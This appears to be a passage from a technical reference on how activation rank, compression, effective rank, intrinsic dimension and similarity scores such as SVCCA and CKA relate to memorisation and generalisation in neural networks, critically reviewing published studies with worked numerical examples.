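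According to the published list of architectures, the final convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 networks has no ReLU. This is the only layer in which the researchers report that classes come together. Without a ReLU, its activations could be negative. NMF cannot reproduce negative values, and the argument about masks would not apply. The list may contain an error, but otherwise the researchers would have had to change the activations before factorising them.

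Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure memorisation by layer more directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They give every training example an extra random label and attach a small classifier at a chosen depth to predict it. If the classifier succeeds, the representation at that depth must carry enough detail to identify individual examples. This method requires the added classifier and more training, whereas the NMF test works on a finished network.

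### Networks trained on correct labels

Random labels are an extreme case, so Collins and his co-authors also trained 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers on the correct labels. They varied the batch size, the optimisation algorithm and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each network, they compared the area under the curve with the error on test images:

| Compression method | Correlation with generalisation error |
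|---|---|
| NMF | −0.82 |
| PCA | −0.64 |
| Random ablation | −0.61 |

The paper prints the PCA figure as −.064 in two places. This must be a misprint, because the text ranks PCA above random ablation. The correlations are negative because networks that tolerate compression make fewer errors on new images.

This is the strongest result for the method. It uses ordinary labels, so it does not depend on how the researchers sorted randomised batches. With 96 independent networks, the correlation for NMF would be uncertain by only about 0.07 either way, so its lead over PCA is probably real. However, changing a training setting may affect both compressibility and test error. If stronger weight decay makes activations easier to compress and also reduces test error, the two will be correlated even if compressibility predicts generalisation no better than the weight decay does.

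The researchers also tried the method for early stopping, or ending training before memorisation starts to harm performance on new data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (10,000 batches of 100 images) and measured test error every half epoch. In the three runs they show, the area under the NMF curve peaked almost exactly when the test loss was lowest, at around the fifth epoch.

The researchers did only three runs and smoothed the curves over two epochs on either side of each point, which is wide compared with a turning point at epoch five. Someone using the method during training would also have to continue past the peak to recognise it. Test loss is also an imperfect target, since it can rise while accuracy holds steady if the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The usual approach is to set aside some labelled images and check the accuracy on them. The NMF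 test lets the engineer train on those images as well, but it needs more computation. Ten single-class batches and three layers at each of 40 checks require 1,200 factorisations for every value of k.

Collins and his co-authors also looked for differences between classes within a single network, VGG-19. They took 50 training images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The area under the curve for a class had a correlation of 0.78 with test accuracy on that class. This result is less impressive than it looks, because VGG-19 misclassifies some of its training images, and a class with low accuracy before compression will tend to have a small area however well its activations compress. Training accuracy alone might predict test accuracy about as well, but Collins and his co-authors do not report that comparison.

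They also reversed the test by removing the patterns and passing on only the remainder, A − O F. According to the text, this did the most damage in networks without randomised labels. The heading of the figure's caption has the opposite result, that the patterns matter more in networks with induced memorisation. The heading is probably wrong, because the rest of the caption seems to match the text. The text also fits the main result, since removing a few patterns should be especially harmful if they hold nearly everything a network needs to recognise a class.

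Collins and his co-authors use this result to qualify the conclusion of Morcos and colleagues that networks which generalise well depend less on single directions. In the experiments by Collins's team, this was true of randomly chosen directions but not of the main directions found by NMF or PCA.

### Later predictors of generalisation

In 2020, the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) competition set a stricter standard for such measures. The organisers asked for a measure that predicts how well a trained network will generalise, and hoped that a robust one would also help to explain why deep learning works (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*).

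Entrants received trained networks and their training data, and had to rank the networks by generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that all the networks had roughly the same training accuracy. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out that ranking them by gap is therefore almost the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Entrants could develop their measures on four tasks, but the final score depended only on four other tasks that were unknown to them.

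Unlike the correlation of −0.82, the scoring also corrects for training settings such as depth, learning rate and batch size. It calculates how much information the order of two networks on the measure gives about the order of their generalisation gaps, once these settings are known. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) explains how to divide this information by the remaining uncertainty about the gaps, which gives a value between 0 and 1. A measure that only reflects weight decay would score close to 0 when the comparison holds weight decay fixed.

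Nobody appears to have evaluated the NMF test on the PGDL networks, although the data are public. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) describes a PGDL entry that combined two related measures. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares the spread of activations within classes with the distance between classes. If two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the index is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The second measure blends training images that have the same label and checks whether the network classifies the blends correctly.

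The index is based on much the same idea as the NMF test, that a good network brings the images of a class together. The index needs no factorisation, and it accounts for the distance between classes, which single-class NMF does not. The entry's measures also gave reasonable estimates from as little as 1% of the training images.

The curve of accuracy against k most closely resembles perturbation response curves, which record how accuracy changes as training images are blended more strongly with others. *Input margins can predict generalization too* counts eleven measures based on perturbation response curves. The main difference is that the perturbation changes the images instead of the activations, so the analyst does not have to choose a layer.

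*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) takes a simpler approach, measuring the network's accuracy on a synthetic test set made by an image generator. On tasks with CIFAR-10 or networks similar to VGG, this method beat all the solutions from the competition's top three teams by a large margin. *Input margins can predict generalization too* notes that the method is useful in practice but does not link generalisation to any property of the network. If the goal is only to choose the better network, there is stronger evidence for this method than for the NMF test. The NMF test is more useful for finding out which layers differ.

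### Separating memorisation in the weights

The NMF test estimates how much a network has memorised but does not remove the memorisation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) look for the parts of the weights that support memorisation and delete them. Their method also works on transformers, whose activations can be negative.

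Loss curvature describes how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised example it tends to be high, because a small change to the weights can destroy the memory. Merullo and his co-authors point out that averaging over many examples reverses this. Suppose 100 examples share a direction with curvature 1, and each also has its own direction with curvature 20. On average, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each example's own direction has only 20/100 = 0.2. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to store individual examples.

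Computing the curvature in every direction would be far too expensive for a large model, so the researchers use an approximation called K-FAC. It starts from the kind of matrix this reference is about. Let A hold the activations entering a weight matrix W, with one column per token or image, and let G hold the slopes of the loss at its outputs in the same way. An SVD of A gives directions v_j with squared singular values μ_j, and an SVD of G gives directions u_i with squared singular values λ_i. The weight matrix is then a sum of simple pieces,

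W = Σ_ij c_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with c_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and the average curvature along each piece is roughly proportional to λ_i μ_j. The edit keeps the pieces with the largest products until they reach a chosen share of the total, and removes the rest. If the λs are 3 and 1 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total of 20 leaves only the first piece, and keeping 75% leaves the first two.

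Merullo and colleagues first tested this on an image transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of its labels randomised. On the mislabelled images they tested, the edit reduced how often the network gave the random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and increased how often it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a network trained without random labels. This gain is more meaningful than the one from compressing VGG-19, because the validation images were not sorted by class.

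They also tested the language model OLMo-2 7B on text it could recite word for word. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. Another method applies an SVD to the weights and discards the smallest components. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training text still recited | Historical quotes still recited | Perplexity |
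|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD of the weights | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The quotes were not used to choose the edits, so they show whether an edit works on memorised text it did not target. On the quotes, the curvature edit did far better than BalancedSubnet but barely better than SVD. Its advantage over SVD was clearer in a smaller model with a billion parameters, which still reproduced 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD. However, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity least in that model.

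Computing curvature needs no labels, because it uses answers drawn from the model's own predictions. But the researchers chose which layers to edit by checking the effect on text they knew the model had memorised. The full procedure therefore needs examples of memorised text, much as the NMF test needs class labels.

The edit reduces factual recall and mathematical ability as well as recitation. The 7B model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rarer kinds of facts, with a 78% drop on the names of companies' chief executives.

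Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions may hold precise calculations as well as memories. Low average curvature shows that few inputs depend strongly on a direction, which can also be true of directions used for rare skills. The NMF test has a similar weakness. If a class contains a few unusual members, such as white tigers among orange ones, a network may need an extra pattern for them even if it has learned to recognise white tigers in general.

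Curvature also has limits as a way of detecting memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and measures curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. During training, the curvature on validation images separates from the curvature on training images as the model begins to memorise. But the curvature peaks when memorisation is already high, so the peak would be a late signal for stopping training. The curvature for an individual image also does not show how often the model copies it.

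## What a high or low activation rank means

The two lines of work from 2018 seem to disagree. Saini and Papalexakis found that poorly trained networks were easier to compress, while Collins and colleagues found that networks which had memorised their training data were harder to compress. Much of the conflict may arise because the first test mixed all ten digits in one matrix and the second used one class at a time. To see how, we need a measure of rank that does not depend on the scale of the activations or on a chosen number of patterns.

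### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed such a measure. It turns the singular values σ_i of a matrix into shares and calculates how even the shares are:

p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

The expression inside exp is the entropy of the shares. Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each, so their entropy is log 4 and their effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.18, although the ordinary rank is still 4. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. The toy layer has singular values of 6.14 and 3.78, so its effective rank is 1.94.

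Some later studies apply the same formula to squared singular values, usually after subtracting each unit's average. Squaring gives the largest values more weight, which lowers the effective rank in the uneven example from 1.18 to 1.003. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

Effective rank can also order two layers differently from reconstruction error at a fixed k. A layer with one singular value of 10 and ten singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 6.3, but a single pattern misses only 9% of its squared activation. A layer with just two singular values, both equal, has a lower effective rank of 2, but a single pattern misses 50% of its squared activation. The orderings differ because the error at k = 1 depends only on how much of the squared activation lies outside the first direction, while effective rank also depends on how many directions that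 remainder is spread across.

### Intrinsic dimension

Both measures count linear directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a surface that may be curved. If the activations of two units trace a circle as an object rotates, they have an effective rank of 2 after centring, but the angle alone is enough to locate any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

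Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN. For each image, they found the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in activation space and took their ratio μ. If the points are about equally dense out to the second neighbour, μ follows a known distribution that depends only on the dimension d. Maximising the likelihood for N points gives

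d = N / Σ_i log μ_i

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as its nearest in one dimension, but only about 6% farther in 18 dimensions. The method tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20.

Unlike effective rank, this estimate of intrinsic dimension is not computed from the singular values. Ansuini and colleagues generated random data with the same covariance as the activations in the last hidden layer of the image classifier VGG-16. The random data had a far higher intrinsic dimension than the activations, although any rank computed from the covariance would be the same for both.

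The estimate still depends on the scale of individual directions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate enough makes a high-dimensional surface look one-dimensional. Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect by adding a random brightness to each MNIST digit, which reduced the estimate for the pixels from about 13 to about 3. The digits were as varied as before, but differences in brightness now dominated the distances between them.

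### What happens to classes late in training

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that continue to train after they have stopped making errors on their training images. They trained three kinds of network on seven image data sets for 300 or 350 epochs, with the same number of images in every class. In the last layer before the classifier, they found four connected trends:

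1. The activations of each class shrink towards the class average.
2. After subtracting the overall average, the class averages approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The classifier comes to choose whichever class average is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. Suppose three classes have collapsed to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their average gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These three points form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and the cosine between any two is −1/2. With C classes, the cosine is −1/(C − 1) and the class averages spread evenly over C − 1 directions, so the effective rank after centring is exactly C − 1.

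Without centring, the three-class matrix has rank 3 because the overall average adds a direction. A ten-class layer would have nine large singular values with centring and up to ten without. Sanyal and colleagues saw a similar number, about ten, in a CIFAR-10 network.

### Reconciling the 2018 findings

The covariance of a batch is the sum of two parts:

total variation = variation between class averages + variation within classes

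A single-class batch contains only the second part. As the activations for a class move closer to one point, their columns become more alike, and eventually one pattern reproduces them all. A low rank therefore suggests that the network treats members of the class alike, as Collins and colleagues expected.

In a batch of mixed classes, activations vary both between and within classes, and training can change these two kinds of variation in opposite directions. At first the network separates few classes, so the class averages may occupy few directions. As it learns to separate more classes, the number of directions grows towards C − 1, where C is the number of classes, and the rank can rise. Later, the variation within classes shrinks and the rank can fall. A low rank over mixed classes can therefore mean either that the network has not yet separated the classes, or that it has separated them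 and discarded nearly everything else.

The first of these meanings could explain Saini and Papalexakis's MNIST result, since their networks trained for one epoch or less. Full collapse predicts the opposite result. With ten digits, a fully collapsed layer has at most ten distinct columns, so NMF could reproduce it exactly with ten patterns, the fewest they tried. A well-trained network would then have the lowest error at every k, but their best network had the highest. Their later VGG-11 run fits collapse better, because the error followed the test loss over more than 200 epochs. Activation scale could also explain the results, so this account is plausible but untested.

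Collapse also matches the compression test only loosely, because it describes one list of activations per image, whereas Collins and colleagues factorised convolutional layers by position. Even if all the images of a class were identical, a 4 × 4 grid could still contain 16 different columns, one per position, and the factorisation could need several patterns.

Collapse alone also doesn't show whether a network has learned or memorised, because none of the four trends depends on whether the training labels are correct. If a network trained on random labels collapsed too, its activations for all the images labelled "dog" would end up at one point, whatever the images showed. In a last-layer test on batches sorted by training label, it would look as simple as a good network. The difference would have to appear in earlier layers, and Collins and colleagues did find it mainly between the sixth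 and tenth of eleven layers.

### Where the collapse account stops

Collapse happens gradually. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that characteristics of collapse begin to appear before training error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues measured the activations of training images, and the activations of new images may not collapse in the same way. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in which the activations of test images do not collapse.

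Researchers also disagree about whether collapse is good for a network. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial images improved during collapse. They had chosen the learning rate that gave the best final test error, so their results describe well-tuned networks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or on new tasks. The result for new tasks is easier to explain, because a network that maps every dog to the same point cannot tell breeds apart. This loss of detail is an extreme form of the trade-off that Sanyal and colleagues found with their low-rank penalty.

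The prediction of C − 1 directions also assumes balanced classes and a layer with at least C − 1 units. ResNet-18 has only 512 units in its last hidden layer, so its activations there cannot span the 999 equally spread directions predicted for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Intrinsic dimension and test accuracy

Ansuini and colleagues compared 14 networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGGs and five ResNets. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer using about 2,000 training images from all the categories. It ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. They compared it with top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct class is not among the network's five top-ranked classes. The correlation was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 within the five ResNets.

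Here, a lower dimension across mixed classes was associated with better networks, which contradicts the simple rule that a mixed batch should have a high rank. The networks had finished training, so they had presumably passed the stage at which new classes add directions. The estimate is also of a different kind, because with about two images per category, most of an image's neighbours must come from other categories. The estimate therefore probably reflects how the network arranges similar categories more than how tightly it packs each one.

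The correlations are striking but come from only a few networks. The five ResNets differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are more accurate, so depth could explain both the dimension and the accuracy. The dimension may also be an unreliable guide to when to stop training. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell sharply at first and then rose slowly without much overfitting.

Within each network, the dimension usually rose in the early layers and then fell. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that estimates varied between layers in all earlier studies, so a comparison of networks has to use matching layers. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with shuffled labels, it reached zero training error, but the dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network instead of falling. This result, from a mixed batch, agrees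 with Collins and colleagues that memorisation goes with more complex activations.

A linear measure, the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, did much worse. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, this number was about 200, while the intrinsic dimension was about 18. It also changed across the layers in much the same way in a trained network as in one with random weights. Effective rank uses the same linear information, so it may also be a poor way to judge supervised classifiers.

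### Choosing self-supervised models by rank

Rank is most clearly useful in practice when there are no labels. In self-supervised learning, a network is trained on unlabelled images, often to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. It could do this by giving the same output for every image. In a milder form of this failure, called dimensional collapse, the outputs vary in too few directions. This differs from neural collapse, in which the classes stay well separated.

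In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing between training runs by the effective rank of the network's outputs on 25,600 training images. They reasoned that a linear classifier's scores cannot have a rank much above that of its input, so its best possible training accuracy grows with the input's rank until that rank exceeds the number of classes. This argument does not cover new images, so they checked separately that training and test accuracy rise together and that a model's rank on one data set predicts its rank on others.

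In one study, researchers trained 110 ResNet-50 models with five self-supervised methods and tested them on 11 data sets. Among models trained with the same method, a higher rank generally went with better accuracy. Picking the setting with the highest rank, instead of the one with the highest labelled validation accuracy, lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

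Garrido and colleagues caution that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Some failed models had full rank, and one method's best model on photographs of cars did not have the highest rank. The researchers also advise against comparing different methods by rank, because methods differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

An earlier measure, α-ReQ, is based on how quickly the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix decrease. It is calculated by fitting the curve λ_i ∝ i^(−α), and values of α near 1 are considered best. With α = 1, the eigenvalues fall in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With α = 2, they fall much faster, as 1, 1/4, 1/9. Garrido and colleagues found that the curve often fitted the outputs poorly. When they used α-ReQ to choose the learning rate for one method, the resulting model scored 36.2%, while RankMe's choice scored 59.7%, the best available.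 On the other data sets, α-ReQ's choices scored slightly higher in five of nine comparisons, but in two they were 7 and 8 points behind RankMe's, so RankMe's choices scored higher on average.

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that effective rank detects collapse reliably but does not capture quality well, because it counts every direction with high variance, whether or not that direction is useful. Rescaling activations can raise the rank without adding information. In the layer with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, multiplying the activations along the three weak directions by 97 raises the effective rank from 1.18 to 4. A linear classifier could undo the change by dividing its weights on those directions by 97.

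### Counting only useful directions

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, tried to solve this problem by treating each image as a class of its own, with altered versions of the image as its members. Let Σ_b be the covariance between the averages of different images and Σ_w the covariance between versions of the same image. LiDAR is the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues of

Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

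LiDAR divides the variation between images by the variation between altered versions of the same image. Suppose two directions both have a variance of 1 between images, but versions of the same image have a variance of 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The ratios are 100 and 1, so LiDAR, which is the effective rank of these ratios, is about 1.06. The variation between images alone would give an effective rank of 2. The second direction adds little to LiDAR because it does not help to recognise an image after alteration. LiDAR rewards the same two things as neural collapse, a wide spread between groups and a small spread within them, but needs no labels.

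Thilak and colleagues tested it on several methods, including I-JEPA, which hides parts of an image and learns to predict their representations from the rest. The table compares each measure's ordering of I-JEPA models with their ordering by ImageNet accuracy, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The researchers varied one setting at a time in the grid search and all settings together in the random search. The last column gives the accuracy of the grid-search model selected using each measure. The best model in that search scored 70.6%.

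| Measure | τ, grid search | τ, random search | Accuracy of chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.58 | 0.83 | 56.8% |
| RankMe on altered images | 0.75 | 0.90 | 67.9% |
| LiDAR | 0.82 | 0.84 | 67.9% |

The model selected using RankMe scored almost 14 points below the best model, so the small average loss that Garrido and colleagues reported does not hold for every method. In I-JEPA, rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

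However, the table supports LiDAR less strongly than Thilak and colleagues suggest. Computing RankMe on altered images closed most of the gap with LiDAR in the grid search, led to an equally good choice of model and gave the best ordering in the random search. Much of the improvement may therefore come from altering the images rather than from dividing by Σ_w. Plain RankMe also did far better in the random search than in the grid search, perhaps because the random search produced more obviously failed runs. This would fit the hypothesis that rank is more useful for detecting failure than for ordering good models.

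### Rank during language-model training

A language model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than its last layer has units, and some tokens are much more common than others. This breaks both assumptions behind the C − 1 prediction, so there is no obvious rank that a language model's activations should have.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed effective rank through the training of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They ran about 10,000 texts through each saved version of a model and took the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. They used the squared version of effective rank. While the loss fell almost steadily, the rank went through three phases:

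1. It dropped quickly while the learning rate was increasing. The models' output at this stage was repetitive and paid little attention to context.
2. It then grew by a factor of two to three. The models' predictions came to agree more closely with the frequencies of short phrases in the training data.
3. It fell again. Agreement with phrase frequencies levelled off or declined slightly, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply.

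The sequence appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, though OLMo-2 7B later went through further rises and falls. Li and colleagues describe the second phase as memorisation, but they measured agreement with phrase statistics, not recall of individual training examples.

To explain the phases, they analysed a small linear model trained with the usual loss. The model learned frequent classes first and spread them out, which raised the rank. Rare classes then had to share directions already in use, and the strongest direction grew fastest, which lowered the rank. This final fall disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for all of them. Papyan and colleagues' experiments on small data sets met both conditions, so the fall in language models probably has a different cause from neural collapse.

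Rank also changed during post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Li and colleagues tracked one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three of them:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Answers that a program can check | Falls |

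After reinforcement learning, the last training stage, the model was more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Li and colleagues interpret the lower rank as a sign that the model's answers became less varied. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence comes from one training recipe, and reinforcement learning could reduce both rank and variety without one causing the other.

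### Does rank add anything to size and loss?

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) proposed *Diff-eRank*, which uses rank to evaluate finished language models. For each sentence, they centre the tokens' activation vectors, scale each vector to length 1 and compute the effective rank of the covariance matrix. Diff-eRank is the value for an untrained copy of the model minus the value for the trained one. They interpret a large difference as a sign that training has removed redundant information.

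They tested it on the OPT family of models. These are the results for two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| OPT model size | OpenBookQA accuracy | Diff-eRank | PIQA accuracy | Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.6% | 1.41 | 61.9% | 4.65 |
| 1.3B | 33.2% | 2.14 | 71.4% | 6.29 |
| 2.7B | 37.0% | 2.34 | 73.3% | 6.77 |
| 6.7B | 36.0% | 2.28 | 75.6% | 6.95 |
| 13B | 36.6% | 3.03 | 76.7% | 7.27 |

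Accuracy and Diff-eRank mostly rise together, but almost anything else that grows with model size would also rise with accuracy. Among the three largest models, where OpenBookQA accuracy barely changes, the one with by far the highest Diff-eRank is not the most accurate. A larger Diff-eRank also does not always mean a lower rank after training. A model whose rank falls from 10 to 8 has a Diff-eRank of 2, while one whose rank falls from 12 to 9 has a Diff-eRank of 3 but ends with the higher rank.

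A model's size stays fixed during training, but its loss keeps falling. In the Pythia models, accuracy on SciQ science questions rose both while the rank was growing and while it was shrinking. The same rank can therefore occur twice in one run with different accuracies, and the rank alone cannot distinguish the two points, though the loss usually would.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations and measured accuracy on SciQ. OLMo-2 7B's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 15.5% when they kept only the ten strongest directions, and to 30.8% when they kept the strongest 50. When they removed only the ten strongest, accuracy was 96.6%. They take this as support for measures that use the whole spectrum. The results also show a weakness of effective rank. Because it weights directions by their variance, the strongest ones can have a large influence on the rank even when the model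 can answer the questions without them.

Neither paper's main experiments compare models of the same size and loss, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. A more direct test would be to train many models of one size with different random seeds, data mixtures and learning rates, and save each when it reached the same loss. If effective rank still predicted which models did better on new tasks, engineers could use it to learn something about a model that they couldn't learn from its size and loss.

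## Comparing networks by similarity scores

Effective rank describes one network at a time, and two layers with the same rank can represent their inputs very differently. We cannot compare layers directly by matching unit 1 with unit 1, because the order of the units is arbitrary. If we swap units 1 and 3 of the toy layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network gives the same outputs, but the first row of A now describes a different unit. Reordering the units often doesn't solve the problem, because layers can differ in size. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) also point out in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* that it is difficult to find one-to-one matches between the units of separately trained networks.

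Two networks can be compared by running the same inputs through both, so that each column stands for the same input in both matrices. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit by its row of A, which lists its activations over these inputs, and a layer by all the weighted sums of its rows. Two layers are then alike if weighted sums of their rows give similar lists, even if their individual units differ.

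Raghu and colleagues flatten convolutional layers in one of two ways, depending on whether the layers' positions correspond. They do correspond when comparing the same layer in two copies of a network, so each position is treated as a separate input. For layers whose grids do not correspond, they unroll the whole layer into one column per image.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Let A and B hold the activations of two layers for the same inputs, with each unit's average subtracted. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's units, wᵀA, and a weighted sum of B's units, sᵀB, that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on. If the units of each layer are linearly independent, the correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of

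(A Aᵀ)^(−1/2) A Bᵀ (B Bᵀ)^(−1/2)

SVCCA (singular vector CCA) adds a step before this:

1. Apply SVD to each layer and keep enough directions to explain 99% of its variance.
2. Run CCA on the directions that remain.
3. Average the correlations.

Raghu and colleagues included the SVD because they found that many weak directions were mostly noise. In one layer of 512 units, the 25 most important SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that layers near the input generally settled first.

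CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of either layer. For example, the toy layer and the earlier two-unit layer [2 1 3 4; 1 2 3 2] are built from the same two pattern strengths, so both correlations and the SVCCA score are 1. The SVCCA score stays the same after such a transformation only if the SVD keeps the same directions. If we multiply unit 3 of the toy layer by ten, the weaker of the layer's two directions has only 0.5% of the variance, so SVCCA discards it.

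Morcos and colleagues found that many of the correlations were still changing long after a network's accuracy had levelled off. They concluded that an unweighted average gives too much influence to directions the network does not need. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, is

PWCCA = Σ_i α_i ρ_i, with α_i proportional to Σ_j |h_i · a_j|

Here h_i is the list of values of the i-th weighted sum of A's units, scaled to length 1, and a_j is the j-th row of A. The weights α_i add up to 1. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a PWCCA of 0.78, while their plain average is 0.6. Because the weights come from A alone, swapping the two layers can change the score.

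### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships between inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used measures. The linear version works as follows:

1. Subtract each unit's average from A and from B.
2. Compute K = AᵀA and L = BᵀB. Each is a table with one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations.
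3. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between them.

The result is

CKA = ‖A Bᵀ‖² / (‖A Aᵀ‖ ‖B Bᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the toy layer and the two-unit layer, this gives 59/√(226 × 31), or 0.70. The layers contain the same information, so SVCCA gives 1, but they place the four images at different relative distances, which lowers CKA.

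The following table shows which changes to layer A affect each score:

| Change to layer A | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying all activations by one number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotating the activation space | No effect | Can change it | No effect |
| Rescaling units separately | No effect if the SVD keeps the same directions | Can change it | Can change it |

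A similarity score could reasonably ignore all invertible linear transformations, since the next layer's weights can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues object that training itself depends on the scale of different directions, and that separately trained networks tend to share their strongest directions. They also prove that a measure with this invariance is useless when there are too few inputs. Once a layer has as many independent units as there are inputs, weighted sums of its units can produce any list of values, one per input, so CCA finds perfect correlations with every other layer. Convolutional layers are especially prone to this problem because they can easily have 100,000 units when unrolled.

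CKA has a milder version of the same problem. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard score approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the ratio of units to inputs grows. A corrected version removes this bias and ranges from −1 to 1. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with about 10,000 ImageNet images.

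Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same design but different starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. PWCCA was right 11.1% of the time and SVCCA 9.9% or 15.1%, depending on how its correlations were summarised. These rates are close to guessing. On transformers, all the measures passed the test.

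### Do good networks resemble each other?

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to test whether networks that generalise are more alike than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with one shared set of random labels. All ten reached nearly zero training loss. The early layers were about equally similar in both groups, but in later layers the generalising networks resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. A memorising network was no more similar to another memorising network than to one trained on the correct labels.

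This fits the compression experiments of Collins and colleagues, who found memorisation mainly in later layers. It also suggests that networks can memorise the same labels in many ways. At the output, networks within each group agreed with each other on the training images, as they had to, but only the generalising networks agreed on test images.

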